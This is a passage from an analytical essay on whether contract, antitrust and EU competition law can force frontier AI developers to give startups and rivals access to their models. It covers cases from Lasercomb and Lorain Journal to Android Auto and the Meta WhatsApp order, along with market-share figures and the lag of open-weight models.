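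A similar dispute over a database has reached court. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes how Fastcase, a legal data company, accused the AI company Alexi of using its data for purposes their licence did not allow. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product. Fastcase cut Alexi off by ending the licence before it sued for breach of contract, among other claims. On 10 December 2025, Alexi asked for an emergency order and a preliminary injunction.

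### *Lasercomb* and California law

If a developer did own a copyright in what it sold, a no-competing clause could make that copyright unenforceable. Lasercomb made software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard into boxes. Its standard licence barred customers from developing their own die-making software for 99 years. One customer made unauthorised copies of the program and sold an imitation. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, refused to enforce the copyright even against this customer. It held that Lasercomb had misused its copyright by trying to suppress independent work that the copyright did not cover. The defendants didn't have to prove an antitrust violation. The court still upheld a finding that they had committed fraud.

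The ruling gives an AI customer limited help, because misuse is a defence to a copyright claim, and a developer that sues for breach of contract may never make one. Lasercomb's ban was also much wider. It barred customers from writing any die-making software, even without Lasercomb's program. Anthropic's clause forbids customers to use Claude to build a competing product, so a customer that builds one without Claude doesn't breach it. Henderson and Lemley overstate the wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms when they describe the AI clauses as an attempt to prevent "any competition at all" by companies that use a model's output. In practice, the difference may be small for a company whose programmers use Claude every day, because it would struggle to show that they had built the competing product without it.

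California law may be more helpful to customers, but it doesn't automatically void a no-competing clause between businesses. Section 16600 of the state's business code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Henderson and Lemley cite it as a ban on all non-compete agreements. That is roughly right for employees, who can usually ignore such a promise after they leave a job. For contracts between businesses, however, the California Supreme Court decided in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that judges must weigh a restraint's benefits to competition against its harm. A startup would therefore have to show that the clause harmed competition, and the developer could answer that a narrow ban on distillation protects its investment.

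### When a condition becomes an antitrust violation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so a customer or rival can use it to challenge a contractual ban on building competing models even if the developer has no monopoly. Treating the ban as a condition of access also helps a plaintiff avoid the strict test for refusals to deal that courts draw from *Trinko* and *Aspen Skiing*.

The leading case on conditions that a seller places on its customers is *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951). The *Journal* was the only daily newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, and reached almost every family in the city. After a radio station opened nearby, the paper refused to carry advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on the station. Most of these businesses needed the newspaper, so the station lost customers. The Supreme Court held that the publisher had attempted to monopolize, and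 rejected its argument that it was free to choose its customers. The businesses were the publisher's customers, not its rivals, but the condition harmed a rival by keeping them from advertising on the station.

Facebook's platform rules are a closer parallel to AI terms. Facebook let other companies connect their apps to its network through APIs but, according to a lawsuit by a group of states, barred competing social networks and apps that linked to or integrated with those networks. In 2013 it also barred apps that replicated its core functions. In *New York v. Facebook* (2021), a federal judge in Washington dismissed the states' claims. He reasoned that any refusal to deal with rivals can be restated as a condition, because a firm that won't supply competitors is in effect offering to supply anyone who doesn't compete. He therefore applied the strict test for refusals. He also distinguished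 *Lorain Journal*, because Facebook limited only what apps could do on Facebook's platform and left developers free to work with its rivals elsewhere.

The US Justice Department objected to both steps. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, Kades (2023) distinguished Facebook's conduct from a refusal to deal, in which a firm keeps something to itself. Facebook had opened its platform to app developers and then, the states alleged, used that access to discourage them from working with its competitors. Kades saw no support in *Lorain Journal* for an exception covering a firm's own platform. He noted that in the government's case against Microsoft, the courts had examined restrictions that applied only to programs running on Windows. He also thought that a court should consider the judge's point about the rules' limited reach as part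 of Facebook's justification for them, after deciding which test to use.

The Department did not persuade the appeals court in Washington, which upheld the dismissal in April 2023. The court reasoned that the policy had not stopped developers from dealing with Facebook's competitors. In 2022, in the parallel case *FTC v. Facebook*, the same trial judge let the FTC challenge Facebook's acquisitions but not its platform rules, which Facebook had dropped in 2018. Kades argued only that courts should not judge such conditions as refusals to deal, not that all of them are illegal.

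In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it. A federal judge in the Northern District of California allowed the case to go ahead. A startup might make a very similar claim about a no-competing clause, though the judge decided only that the claim against LinkedIn was plausible. A court in California may therefore be more receptive to a challenge than the Facebook rulings suggest.

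### Which clause is most exposed?

A clause's legal risk depends on how much it restricts beyond the developer's own model. The table compares the two kinds of clause developers use with a third, stricter kind that does not appear in the standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

| Clause | What the customer gives up | Main weakness in a contract suit | Main weakness under competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
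| No training on outputs | Using the model's answers to train a rival model | Copyright law may displace the claim | Fairly small: the customer can still compete using other data |
| No competing product of any kind | Using the model in any product that competes with the developer's | The meaning of "competing" is uncertain | It covers companies that copy nothing |
| No dealing with rivals | Buying from, or supplying, other developers | Few, since the clause has little to do with copying | It takes customers away from rivals |

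A ban on customers dealing with rivals would be the restriction most vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. If Anthropic sold Claude only to companies that bought nothing from OpenAI, it would be doing to OpenAI what the *Journal* did to the radio station. Even the reasoning in the Facebook cases would not protect Anthropic, because the restriction would cover purchases unrelated to Claude. Anthropic also could not easily defend the ban as protection against copying.

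The plaintiff would still have to show that the clause closed off a large part of the market. The appeals court in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) observed that Section 1 cases usually require exclusive contracts to cover roughly 40% or 50% of the market, and that a monopolist's contracts may violate Section 2 even if they cover less. If Anthropic imposed the clause on every customer, its estimated 40% share of business spending on model APIs in 2025 would put it near the lower figure. OpenAI's 27% share would probably fall short.

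Anthropic's ban on competing products is more vulnerable under competition law than any other clause that developers use. A legal research startup that builds on Claude and trains no model does nothing that Anthropic could call distillation, yet its product may compete with Anthropic's legal tools. Lemley has argued elsewhere, with Matthew Wansley, that a technology monopolist should be free to refuse direct competitors in its core market but not companies that compete with it in a downstream market. The startup belongs in the second group. Anthropic's related ban on helping others to compete comes somewhat closer to the *Lorain Journal* condition, because a company like Cursor can lose access to Claude because of what its customers do with it. But Cursor can still sell those customers a version that runs on another model.

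A ban on training with a model's outputs is the restriction most likely to fail in a contract suit. But it is the easiest to defend under competition law, because it targets copying and leaves customers free to build competing models in other ways.

Even if the startup successfully challenged any of these clauses, it might not secure access to the model. Anthropic could end the contract with 30 days' notice, and the startup would then have to bring a difficult refusal-to-deal claim.

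## When does European law make a dominant firm open its system?

European law is stricter on dominant firms than American law is. A dominant firm that built a system only for its own use can usually keep it closed unless a rival cannot compete without it. If it built the system for others to use, it has less freedom to exclude a rival, and the rival doesn't have to show that the firm gave up any profit. Both rules apply only to dominant firms, and no European court is known to have applied either to a frontier model.

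### Systems a firm built for itself

In the 1980s each television broadcaster in Ireland sold a weekly guide to its own programmes. A publisher called Magill tried to print all the listings in one magazine, and the broadcasters used their copyright to stop it. In *Magill* (1995), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld an order requiring them to license the listings. Nobody else could supply the information, and the broadcasters' refusal blocked a product that viewers wanted.

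Three years later the Court made clear how exceptional such orders are. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to pay a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court said that Mediaprint would have to agree only if three conditions were met:

1. The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking for access.
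2. The refusal had no objective justification.
3. The network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could still sell his paper by post and in shops, even if those routes suited him less. He also had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a publisher with Mediaprint's circulation, not just for a paper as small as his. An AI startup would find this standard hard to meet. It may be unable to afford to train a frontier model, but the test is whether a company of the developer's size could train one, and several companies have already done so.

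This strictness is partly meant to protect the incentive to invest, as in the United States, according to the law firm Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025).

*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas, which IMS used to report drug sales. Drug companies had organised their sales teams around those areas and did not want a competitor's figures in any other form. IMS claimed copyright in the map and refused to license it. The Court held that a competitor seeking such a licence must, among other things, intend to offer something new that the owner doesn't offer and that customers might want. It left the German court to decide whether this competitor did. A rival developer that wanted Claude's outputs to build another general-purpose assistant might fail that condition.

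The General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, applied the conditions less strictly in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had withheld technical information that competing server software needed to work smoothly with Windows PCs. Competitors still made some sales, but the court held that surviving in a few niches did not count as effective competition. It also accepted that the refusal was harmful because it limited technical development, and did not require the Commission to identify a particular new product that customers had been denied.

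In Novell's American case, the deciding factor was that Microsoft expected an immediate increase in profit. The European judges looked instead at how the refusal affected competitors and customers. Under their approach, a developer could not defend cutting off a startup simply by showing that it had immediately gained the startup's customers.

### Systems a firm built for others

Slovak Telekom owned the telephone lines running into Slovak homes, and telecommunications law required it to let competitors use them. The Commission fined it for offering access on unfair terms. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to prove that the lines were indispensable. That strict test is meant to protect a company's freedom to refuse access, which the law had already taken from Slovak Telekom. In *Trinko*, by contrast, Verizon's legal duty to share had counted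 against the antitrust claim.

The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 matters more for AI developers because it concerned a system that its owner had opened voluntarily. Android Auto is Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding and reserving charging stations, compatible with the system. Google refused, saying that only media and messaging apps could run on Android Auto because it had built no template for other kinds. It later also cited security and the resources needed to create a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

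Google mainly argued that JuicePass had gained users without Android Auto and therefore did not need it, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025). In its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that refusing access can be abusive even if the app could survive without the platform. This applies when the dominant firm developed the platform intending to let others use it, and the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers. The app's growth does not rule out harm either, since competition might have grown faster with access.

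The Court said a dominant firm may refuse if opening the platform would compromise its security or integrity, or if compatibility is technically impossible. Otherwise the firm must build the missing template within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate price. The Court was answering questions from an Italian court, which still had to decide Google's case.

The European Commission has since gone a little further than the Court. According to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission adopted final guidelines on exclusionary abuses on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance. The Court spoke of digital platforms, but the Commission applies the same reasoning to any "input" that a dominant firm developed for others to use, including services, data and intellectual property. It reserves the strict conditions for inputs that a firm developed solely for itself. In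 other cases, it asks whether the firm has departed from normal competition and whether its conduct could exclude rivals.

One example in the guidelines of conduct that may also be abusive is cutting off an existing customer that competes with the supplier in a later stage of production, if the customer's orders were ordinary. The example comes from *Commercial Solvents* (1974), in which a chemical group stopped selling the raw material for a tuberculosis drug to an Italian drug maker after deciding to make the drug itself. A developer that launched a coding tool and then closed a coding startup's account would be doing much the same.

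The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that courts may read the law more narrowly than it does. The law firm White & Case notes in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* that the Commission moderated several contested parts of its 2024 draft. Alden Abbott still objects in *Competing Too Well* (2026) that the final version gives the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion.

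### Is a model API built for others?

The argument for applying *Android Auto*'s less strict test to model APIs starts with how developers sell access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google designed their APIs for outside companies, publish prices for them and advertise them to startups. All three also use their models in their own products, but the test applies as long as a firm did not develop its platform solely for itself. Protecting investment is also a weaker reason for a stricter test here, because a developer that has to serve one more customer at its published price still gets paid.

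However, a model does much more for its customers than Android Auto does for an app, and this difference also matters under *AliveCor*. JuicePass already worked on a phone, and Android Auto would only have put it on a second screen. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reports in *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* that the Court distinguished *Bronner* because outside access is the purpose of a digital platform. A developer could reply that its customers are buying a product, not joining a platform. It could add that an app's maker learns little about Google's technology by putting the app on a car's screen, whereas a customer can use a model's answers to train a competitor.

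The case for treating an API as open to others seems to me stronger for application companies than for rival developers. The harm from copying distinguishes a model from Android Auto, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to refuse a legal-software startup that trains no model. A rival that wants to distil the model would use it to build a substitute, not to make an app more attractive, so a court would have good reason to give the developer's investment more weight.

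It is less clear whether the rule covers models that developers supply only to approved customers. Google had opened Android Auto to just two kinds of app, and the Court still held that it might have to accommodate a third. Selling Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations would therefore not by itself put the model outside the rule. Anthropic would defend the restriction on security grounds, but the Court's exception is for the security of the platform itself, and attack code mainly endangers other people's computers. European courts have also been sceptical of dominant firms that act as safety regulators, as in the case of the nail-gun maker Hilti.

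### Access at a price that leaves no profit

European law also differs from US law on price squeezes. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier can abuse its position by leaving rivals no margin between its wholesale and retail prices, even if it had no duty to supply them. The US Supreme Court had rejected that kind of claim in *linkLine* two years earlier.

The developer in the earlier example sells a heavy user its own coding tool for $100 a month but charges a startup $150 for the API access needed to serve that user. European courts mainly ask whether the dominant firm's own retail business could make a profit if it had to pay the wholesale price it charges rivals. At that price, the developer's tool would lose at least $50 a month on this user, so the startup would have a serious claim if the developer dominated the supply of models. The developer could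 reply that most subscribers use far less, so the tool would be profitable overall even at API prices.

A developer might instead give its own tool faster answers or earlier access to new models. The Commission says no general rule stops a dominant firm from favouring its own products. It is more concerned when the firm uses control of one market to gain an advantage in another, and when the difference in treatment has no justification.

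The table shows how these rules might apply to a dominant developer. Cases involving models are untested, so the entries are predictions.

| What the developer does | Closest precedent | Must the startup prove that the model is indispensable? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a model entirely for its own products | *Bronner* | Yes |
| Sells a model through an API but refuses a new application company | *Android Auto* | Probably not |
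| Cuts off an existing customer that competes with its own tool | *Commercial Solvents* | Probably not |
| Supplies the startup at a price that leaves no profit | *TeliaSonera* | No |

Proving dominance is the main obstacle in every row. The Commission thinks dominance is unlikely below a certain market share, and even Anthropic's share of API spending only just reaches that level. Windsurf's complaint would fit *Commercial Solvents* well in other respects, though Anthropic could still point to its shortage of capacity and to OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf.

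### The WhatsApp case

The first major European case about access for AI companies concerns WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an API. Until October 2025, Meta also let companies use the API to offer general-purpose AI assistants, so users could message ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia the same way they would message a travel agent.

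On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban companies whose main service on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Companies that used AI in a supporting role were exempt, so a shop could keep an AI helper for its customers. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, after which Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

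Italy acted first. Its competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November it widened the case to cover WhatsApp's new terms barring rival AI chatbots. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). A Meta spokesperson called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said that chatbots strain systems not designed to support them (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). Brazil's authority also suspended the terms in January 2026.

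Meta then began to replace the ban with a fee. From 16 February it planned to charge developers in Italy $0.0691 for each reply their assistants sent, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. At that rate, a developer whose assistant sent one user ten replies a day would owe Meta about $21 a month for that user, on top of the cost of running the model.

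The Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, which at first excluded Italy. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections and warned that it might impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Meta announced on 4 March that it would readmit rival assistants for a fee. In April the Commission replied that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. In May Meta offered a month of free access, as Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports.

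On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, which meant free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives three grounds for the order:

- Meta appeared to have dominated consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) since at least January 2023.
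- It appeared to be abusing that position by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for others and previously opened to them.
- Waiting for a final decision risked serious and irreparable harm to competition between AI assistants.

The second ground closely follows *Android Auto*. But the Commission had to show only that Meta seemed to be breaking the law "at first sight", and its full investigation continues. Teresa Ribera (2026), who is in charge of EU competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order would last until June 2029 at the latest. She also stressed that the order required Meta only to return to its earlier practice. The Commission therefore did not have to design an access system or set a new price, two of the tasks that make American judges reluctant to order firms to deal with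 rivals. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

According to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta objected that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The objection has some merit, since *Android Auto* allows a dominant firm to charge for access. But Meta had chosen not to charge assistants before October 2025, and a reasonable fee is different from one that no competitor can afford. Ribera said that Meta's fee was not economically sustainable for its rivals.

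The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments from Meta that the Commission rejected: that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure on its systems justified excluding them, and that its fees had restored meaningful access. The rejection of the second argument may worry AI developers, who often cite limited capacity when they turn customers away. They would have a better case than Meta, because running a frontier model for a customer takes far more computing power than carrying the customer's messages.

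Meta appealed to the General Court in August, as its lawyers at Slaughter and May confirm. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, expect the case to test the Commission's use of a rare power. The Commission had used it only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In 2001, before those rules took effect, the Commission ordered IMS Health to license its map during an investigation, but the EU court suspended the order within months.

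The WhatsApp case is about access to users. The order would not make Meta supply a model to anyone, and OpenAI, one of the companies it helps, already has its own model and wants another way to reach people. WhatsApp is also harder to replace than most AI models, because people use the messaging app that their friends and family use. A startup that loses one model can often switch to another without asking its customers to do anything.

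The case does help startups in a narrower way, because the Commission was willing to treat closing an API to competitors as an apparent abuse and to act within eight months of the change in terms. If a developer became dominant, a startup that lost access could ask for the same kind of order. It would probably get back paid access at the old price, since developers have always charged for their APIs.

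### The Digital Markets Act and the United Kingdom

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse. It applies only to companies the Commission has named as "gatekeepers", and only to the services for which it named them. The types of service the Act can cover include operating systems, search engines, messaging, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. A chatbot with enough users might count as a virtual assistant or a search engine. A model sold through an API is harder to fit into these categories, unless the Commission treats it as part of a cloud service.

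The Act can still affect how AI products reach their users. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android features that its own assistant has, as the law firm Hausfeld explains in *Reaching tipping point*. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. The measures let competitors' assistants use a phone's functions, but they don't entitle competitors to use Gemini. WhatsApp also falls under the Act, yet the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta. Hausfeld suggests urgency may explain the choice.

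The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has so far mostly set out principles for AI models. In an April 2024 paper, it called for continuing access to the inputs that AI developers need, a real choice of models for businesses, and fair dealing. It warned that firms controlling important inputs might restrict access to protect themselves from competition. A law passed the same year lets the authority impose rules of conduct on companies with "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave Google that status in general search, including the AI-written answers in search results, but left out the Gemini assistant. Neither the principles nor that decision obliges a developer to supply its model to anyone.

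## Is any frontier model something others cannot do without?

A company that builds applications can probably do without any particular frontier model. In late 2026 several developers sell models of similar ability, and anyone can download a model about as good as the best closed one of three months earlier. A rival developer can also manage without another model's outputs. Outside evaluators do need access to the specific model they are evaluating, because they can't test Claude by examining GPT. But the essential facilities doctrine protects competitors, and most evaluators don't compete with the developers whose models they test.

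### Where does the market end?

A developer's market share depends on which products count as alternatives to its model. Economists usually decide this by imagining that one company controls a group of products and raises the price by 5%. The group is a market if the increase would be profitable. If too many customers would leave, the economists add whatever those customers would buy instead.

The company's profit margin determines how many sales it can lose before the price increase reduces its total profit. Suppose it charges $100 for API usage that costs $60 to provide. Raising the price to $105 lifts its profit on each sale from $40 to $45, so its total profit rises unless it loses more than 5/45 of its sales, or about 11%.

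The narrowest candidate market is one model's outputs, where the developer has a 100% share by definition. For Claude, a loss of 11% seems likely. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, by the expense-management company Ramp, says that OpenAI's Codex does the same tasks more cheaply and that the cost of switching models "is minimal". Courts do sometimes accept a market for a single brand. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court let repair companies argue that parts for Kodak's machines were a separate market, because owners who had already bought an expensive machine could not easily switch brands when Kodak changed its policy on parts. API customers pay by usage and have made no such purchase, so the comparison helps them only if they have spent heavily on adapting a product to one model.

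A market for coding models is more plausible. Menlo Ventures wrote in late 2025 that customers in demanding fields such as coding are "quite price-insensitive" and will pay more for performance. If so, few would move to a weaker model to avoid a 5% price increase. The broadest possible market would include all model APIs, even those used to summarise documents or sort emails, tasks that many cheaper models can do well enough.

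### Whose figures?

The most widely quoted market shares come from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in Menlo's annual report on business spending on AI. They estimate that Anthropic received 40% of API spending in 2025, up from 12% in 2023 and 24% in 2024. Google received 21%, up from 7% in 2023. Most of both companies' gains came from OpenAI's share. In coding, they put Anthropic at 54%, up from 42% six months earlier, and OpenAI at 21%.

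Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which the 2025 report marks with an asterisk. The web page for Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners". Menlo gains if customers see Anthropic as the leader, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. The method is also approximate. In November 2025 Menlo asked 495 American managers how they divided their AI work among models, weighted the answers by how much each company used AI, and compared the results with published accounts. The survey left out European customers, whose choices would matter most in a case before the European Commission.

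Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed large companies at about the same time and found that OpenAI still had around 56% of their spending. The two firms surveyed different customers, but their results differ so much that it's hard to rely on either. Ramp's data come from actual payments rather than survey answers. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI. But these figures can't establish market power either, because a company that spends $20 counts the same as one that spends $20 million.

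Some commentary also overstates the size of the API market. Brookings applies the API shares to a $37 billion market, as do Ramzanali and Rajan, but that figure is Menlo's estimate of all business spending on generative AI in 2025, of which APIs accounted for $12.5 billion. By November 2026 Menlo put business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total, so the 2025 shares describe a much smaller market than today's.

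American courts usually require a larger market share than the European Commission, whose benchmarks for dominance are 40% and 50%. When the Kodak dispute returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1997, the court wrote that a plaintiff generally must show a share of about 65%.

| Candidate market | Largest seller | What the share suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All model APIs, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | Dominance uncertain in Europe, no monopoly in the US |
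| Large companies' spending on models | OpenAI, about 56% | Possible dominance in Europe, probably no monopoly in the US |
| Coding models, 2025 | Anthropic, 54% | Possible dominance in Europe, probably no monopoly in the US |
| Consumer chatbots, December 2025 | ChatGPT, 61.3% | Close to the US threshold, but a startup that needs a model isn't shopping in this market |
| One model's outputs | Its developer, 100% | Monopoly, if a court accepted the market |

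The chatbot figure comes from Abbott and Marar's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University.

A coding startup would have its strongest complaint in Europe, with the market defined as coding models. It would still have to explain what the 54% figure measures, because Tully and colleagues attribute much of the recent rise to Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. The relevant figure for a startup that wants to buy a model is Anthropic's share of supply to outside companies, which could be lower than 54%.

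### How close are the alternatives?

The best closed models get similar scores on general tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks models by an index that combines many benchmarks. On 1 September 2026, the top four were closed and the next four were open-weight. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points, so the four closed models were within three points of each other. Mozilla promotes open software and has reason to stress the small gap, but the index comes from an independent testing company, Artificial Analysis.

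Models have been less evenly matched in coding. Tully and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that Anthropic had led the coding rankings for 18 months. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, came first on most major tests but trailed Claude on a leading test of software repair. Anthropic extended its lead a week later. A startup selling a coding tool would have noticed the difference more than one selling a customer service assistant.

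The usual measure of an open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single figure can mislead. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

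A startup may not be free to choose the best open-weight model, because large companies are wary of Chinese models. These accounted for only 1% of business API usage in 2025, according to Tully and colleagues. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, so the realistic lag for a startup that sells to banks may be six months.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Private tests probably better predict how a model will handle a customer's unfamiliar work. Mozilla adds that open and closed models do about equally well on tasks that would take a person less than eight hours,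 which suggests that many application companies don't need a frontier model.

Frontier models come closest to being irreplaceable, for a time, in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that lag for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber tests in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put slightly older models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

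Anthropic itself has described one such period. It supplied Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and called it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived. A security startup that Anthropic left out in April 2026 would have had a good argument that it could find nothing comparable, but that would no longer have been true by the time a court heard the case.

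### What does it cost to switch, or to build a rival?

Changing models takes little technical work. An application company sends its requests to a different API, rewrites some instructions and checks the results. Many companies already use more than one supplier. Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, double the share a year earlier. Tully and colleagues credit part of Cursor's success to offering customers whichever model was newest, and note that it built its internal model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

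The startup's own customers may be less willing to switch models. Windsurf lost users when it lost access to Claude, even though it could still offer other models. But that loss reflects a preference for one brand, and a court applying *Bronner* would expect a company to accept a less attractive alternative.

Few companies build their own frontier models. Brookings points out that even Apple chose to rely on Google's models instead of developing an equivalent, and that Amodei has attributed the small number of competitors to the cost. Interconnects counts four companies that matter in the supply of closed models through APIs, while the market for open-weight models is far more crowded. New competitors still appear below the very top, as Amazon did when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026, but few companies have Amazon's money.

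### Can a lead of a few months confer power?

Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that frequent changes of leader protect startups, because the market could still be a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has the benefits of a monopoly for the few months before someone overtakes it, so customers always face a monopolist. They think this could even be worse for application companies than an ordinary monopoly, because in a fast-moving field an early advantage in one product can turn into lasting control.

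The argument depends on how quickly a startup's customers leave. Suppose a coding tool without the best model loses 10% of its remaining customers every month. It would lose 27% of its original customers in three months and 47% in six. At 2% a month, it would lose about 6% and 11%. A startup losing customers at the higher rate might not survive until an equivalent model arrived, while one at the lower rate could easily wait. Nobody seems to have published such figures for startups that developers have cut off. Windsurf, the best-known case, regained access to Claude within months.

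Even if the argument is right about the economics, existing law gives it little support. American courts look for lasting monopoly power, and the Commission looks for a high market share over a sustained period. The argument works better as a reason for new legislation, and Ramzanali and Rajan use it that way to support their neutrality rule. It also requires the leader to be well ahead. The top closed models are within three points of each other, so most startups that lose access to the leader can use the runner-up.

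Ramzanali and Rajan also raise a possibility that would be much harder to answer. If models became better than people at improving models, the leading company might stay ahead permanently, and the turnover that now protects customers would stop.

### Is one developer enough?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Ramzanali and Rajan cite several scholars who see signs of this in AI, including Tejas Narechania, who wrote in 2022 about machine learning as a natural monopoly. Training a model costs a lot and serving each extra customer costs comparatively little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers.

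Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 per unit of usage to run, and that customers want 100 million units. A single developer can cover its costs at $15 a unit. If two developers each train a model and split the market, each needs $25. With ten times the demand, one developer would need $6, and two would each need $7. The second developer would then add only a dollar to the break-even price, and competition might easily save customers more than that.

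Whether AI tends towards a natural monopoly depends on whether demand grows faster than the cost of a competitive model. Business spending on AI more than quadrupled in the year to late 2026, but developers have also been spending more on models. Limited computing capacity makes a natural monopoly less likely, because a developer that has to turn customers away, as Anthropic said it did with Windsurf, can't serve the whole market.

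Existing customers may give the leader a second advantage. Slawson explains in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that customers' data help a developer improve its model, which attracts more customers. But Slawson also says that falling computing costs and diminishing returns to scale give latecomers a chance to catch up.

Abbott and Marar think fears of concentration are mistaken. By November 2024, they write, 17 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which had seemed far ahead of everyone a year earlier. They note that people don't choose a chatbot because their friends use it, as they do a social network, and that newcomers can license data or start from an open-weight model. They also argue that developers have substantial running costs because they must keep testing and refining their models. That last argument is weak, since a developer pays for refinement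 whether it has a thousand customers or a million, which favours large companies. The number of laboratories also shows only that many companies could match an old frontier, which the leaders had passed by late 2024. Interconnects notes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Prices offer more direct evidence. In mid-2026, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and that there had been no broad price cuts. By October, however, Kharazian (2026) wrote in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper models were pushing spending down. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch story, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic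 had cut API prices roughly in half. If that is accurate, the two companies probably cannot keep prices above the competitive level. A company without much power over prices can still hurt a particular customer by closing its account, but competition gives that customer other suppliers to turn to.

### Three claimants

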